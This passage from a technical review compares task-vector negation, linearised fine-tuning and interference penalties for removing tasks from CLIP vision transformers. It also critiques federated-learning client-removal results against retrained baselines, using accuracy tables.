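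| Network | Pre-trained | Ordinary | Ordinary vector, linearised network | Trained and used linearised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 48.4 | 24.0 | 14.8 | 10.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | 55.2 | 19.2 | 10.8 | 11.3 |
| ViT-L/14 | 64.4 | 18.0 | 12.1 | 7.9 |

On ViT-B/32, the fully linearised method lowered target accuracy by 13.1 points more than the ordinary method, with almost the same ImageNet accuracy (60.8% and 60.7%). Using the ordinary task vector in a linearised network gave 9.2 of those 13.1 points without any linearised training, and on ViT-B/16 it worked slightly better than a vector trained in the linearised network.

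Curvature is one possible explanation. In a linearised network, adding and subtracting a vector change each output by equal and opposite amounts. In an ordinary network, the two changes can differ in size. If both weights of the earlier product network start at 1, adding (1, 1) raises the output from 1 to 4, but subtracting it lowers the output only to 0. The linearised output changes by 2 in each direction.

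Linearised training gave lower accuracy on the individual tasks than ordinary fine-tuning. The difference was usually small and shrank as the networks grew, but it mattered more for a ViT-B/16 pre-trained to classify ImageNet images without captions. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues added eight task vectors to that network, the linearised model averaged 41.8% and the ordinary one 54.9%, although the linearised model kept a larger share of its single-task accuracy. Pre-training was essential for combining tasks. A linearised ViT-B/32 trained from random weights averaged 27.8% on the individual tasks, but only 3.8% with all eight vectors added.

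### Interference between tasks

A task vector is easy to add or subtract if it changes the outputs only on its own task. In a linearised network, task B's vector changes the output on an image x from task A by exactly J(x)τ_B. Since τ_B is a weighted sum of the Jacobian rows of B's training examples, this change is a weighted sum of tangent-kernel entries between x and those examples. If all these entries are zero, the tasks cannot interfere. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that the kernel directions CLIP used for satellite images were much stronger on those images than on photographs of cars. This separation was much weaker in randomly initialised networks.

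Linearity makes the contributions add up, but unwanted contributions can remain. In *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (Porrello, Buzzega and colleagues, 2026), adding all eight task vectors at full strength to a linearised ViT-B/32 gave an average accuracy of 76.7%, compared with 90.9% for separately fine-tuned ordinary networks. Adding them to the ordinary network gave 32.0%, below the pre-trained model's 48.4%.

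To reduce the remaining interference, Porrello and colleagues add a penalty during training on the average of ‖J(x)τ_B‖² over the other tasks' images. They approximate the matrix needed for this penalty with K-FAC, which LQF uses for preconditioning. The approximation uses 128 images per task and takes about four minutes for all eight tasks, after which the other tasks' images are not needed. The penalty raised accuracy, measured after adding the vectors, to 85.8%.

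The penalty also strengthened negation. On ViT-B/32, ordinary negation lowered target accuracy to 20.4%, linearised negation to 9.3%, and linearised negation with the penalty to 3.4%. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that an untrained ViT-B/32 scored 5.3% on the same eight tasks. A model that scores below an untrained network is probably avoiding correct answers, which could reveal what the developer tried to remove.

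Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, trace interference between tasks to shared features. They prove that tasks relying on separate internal features do not interfere in the linear approximation. Because real tasks share features, their method adds a penalty that makes the columns of each layer's weight change perpendicular to one another. They argue that this also makes different task vectors perpendicular.

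Perpendicular task vectors can still interfere. Suppose task A has two examples with Jacobian rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), and its task vector is (1, 1). Task B's vector, (1, −1), is perpendicular to A's, but adding it raises one of A's outputs by 1 and lowers the other by 1. The proof avoids this case by assuming that the Jacobian of a typical image points in nearly the same direction as its task's vector, which seems unlikely for a task with many classes. The projection P in the one-step update is stricter because it removes any movement that would change the output on a retained example.

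In their experiments on ViT-B/32, the penalty lowered target accuracy after ordinary negation from 25.1% to 18.6%. Linearised negation reached 11.5% without the penalty and 11.4% with it. Linearisation therefore still gave more forgetting. However, linearised training on the larger ViT-L/14 took 281 minutes, compared with 158 for ordinary training, and needed 60% more memory.

The linear approximation remains the standard way to define interference, for example in *A Spectral Framework for Universal Proxy Regularization in Model Merging* (2026). Other recent work tries to make subtraction possible in more situations. *Unmerge* (2026) learns which part of a combined task vector to subtract. Ordinary task vectors can be combined only if they come from the same architecture and starting weights. *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (Park and Cho, 2026) avoids this restriction by transferring a task's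 effect on the outputs instead. All these methods aim to lower performance on a task, and none of their negation results shows agreement with a retrained model.

### Removing a client in federated learning

*Towards Robust Knowledge Removal in Federated Learning with High Data Heterogeneity* (Santi, Salami and Calderara, 2025) compares a subtraction method with an averaging method, each inside and outside the linear regime. Clients jointly fine-tuned a CLIP ViT-B/16, and each also trained a standalone task vector on its own data. When a client leaves, the subtraction method subtracts that client's standalone vector from the shared model. The averaging method discards the shared model and adds the average of the remaining clients' standalone vectors to the pre-trained weights.

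Only the averaging method guarantees exact removal, because nothing in the new model comes from the client that left. The shared model is trained jointly, so each client's updates depend on everyone else's, and subtracting a separately trained vector from it would give the wrong result even in a perfectly linear network. In the two-weight example, subtracting the forgotten example's own solution, (1.5, 1.5), from the joint one, (1, 2), leaves (−0.5, 0.5) instead of the retrained (1, 0). The resulting model outputs −0.5 on the retained example and 0 on the forgotten one, while the retrained model outputs 1 on both.

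The table shows the same pattern. Each cell gives accuracy on the removed client's data, followed by the accuracy of the shared model, in percent. A smaller β means the clients' data is more uneven.

| Data | Retrained | Subtract: ordinary | Subtract: linear | Average the rest: ordinary | Average the rest: linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, β = 0.05 | 59.6 / 91.6 | 55.6 / 89.5 | 10.0 / 73.7 | 58.9 / 84.7 | 54.9 / 84.8 |
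| Satellite images, β = 0.1 | 88.0 / 94.1 | 31.1 / 78.6 | 31.7 / 76.9 | 81.9 / 85.1 | 79.7 / 83.5 |
| Satellite images, β = 0.5 | 93.2 / 96.0 | 77.1 / 29.6 | 14.3 / 53.1 | 91.8 / 94.4 | 86.6 / 91.0 |
| Cars, β = 0.05 | 51.0 / 86.5 | 7.2 / 52.1 | 1.5 / 20.0 | 53.7 / 75.2 | 52.5 / 74.2 |
| Cars, β = 0.1 | 55.8 / 86.3 | 10.5 / 53.9 | 6.4 / 44.5 | 55.6 / 75.1 | 56.9 / 76.8 |
| Cars, β = 0.5 | 80.1 / 87.4 | 26.2 / 48.7 | 0.3 / 2.5 | 74.0 / 80.9 | 71.0 / 79.1 |

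Santi and colleagues treat lower accuracy on the removed client's data as better unlearning and conclude that the linear regime consistently helps. By that measure, it helped subtraction in five of the six settings. But the retrained model still classified 51–93% of the removed client's images correctly, because other clients have similar images. Linear subtraction left accuracy on those images 49 to 80 percentage points lower than retraining did, and in the remaining setting it ruined the shared model.

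The averages of the remaining clients came within about nine points of the retrained model on the removed client's data in every setting. Here linearity brought no clear benefit, and the ordinary networks were closer to retraining in five of the six settings. (The captions disagree on whether the target figures are for the client's training or test images, so small differences mean little. The two ordinary-subtraction figures for satellite images at β = 0.5 may also be swapped.)

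Further training without the removed client reversed most of the accuracy loss from linear subtraction, bringing the shared model back to 85.9–95.0%. It also raised accuracy on the removed client's data again, to between 49% and 90%.
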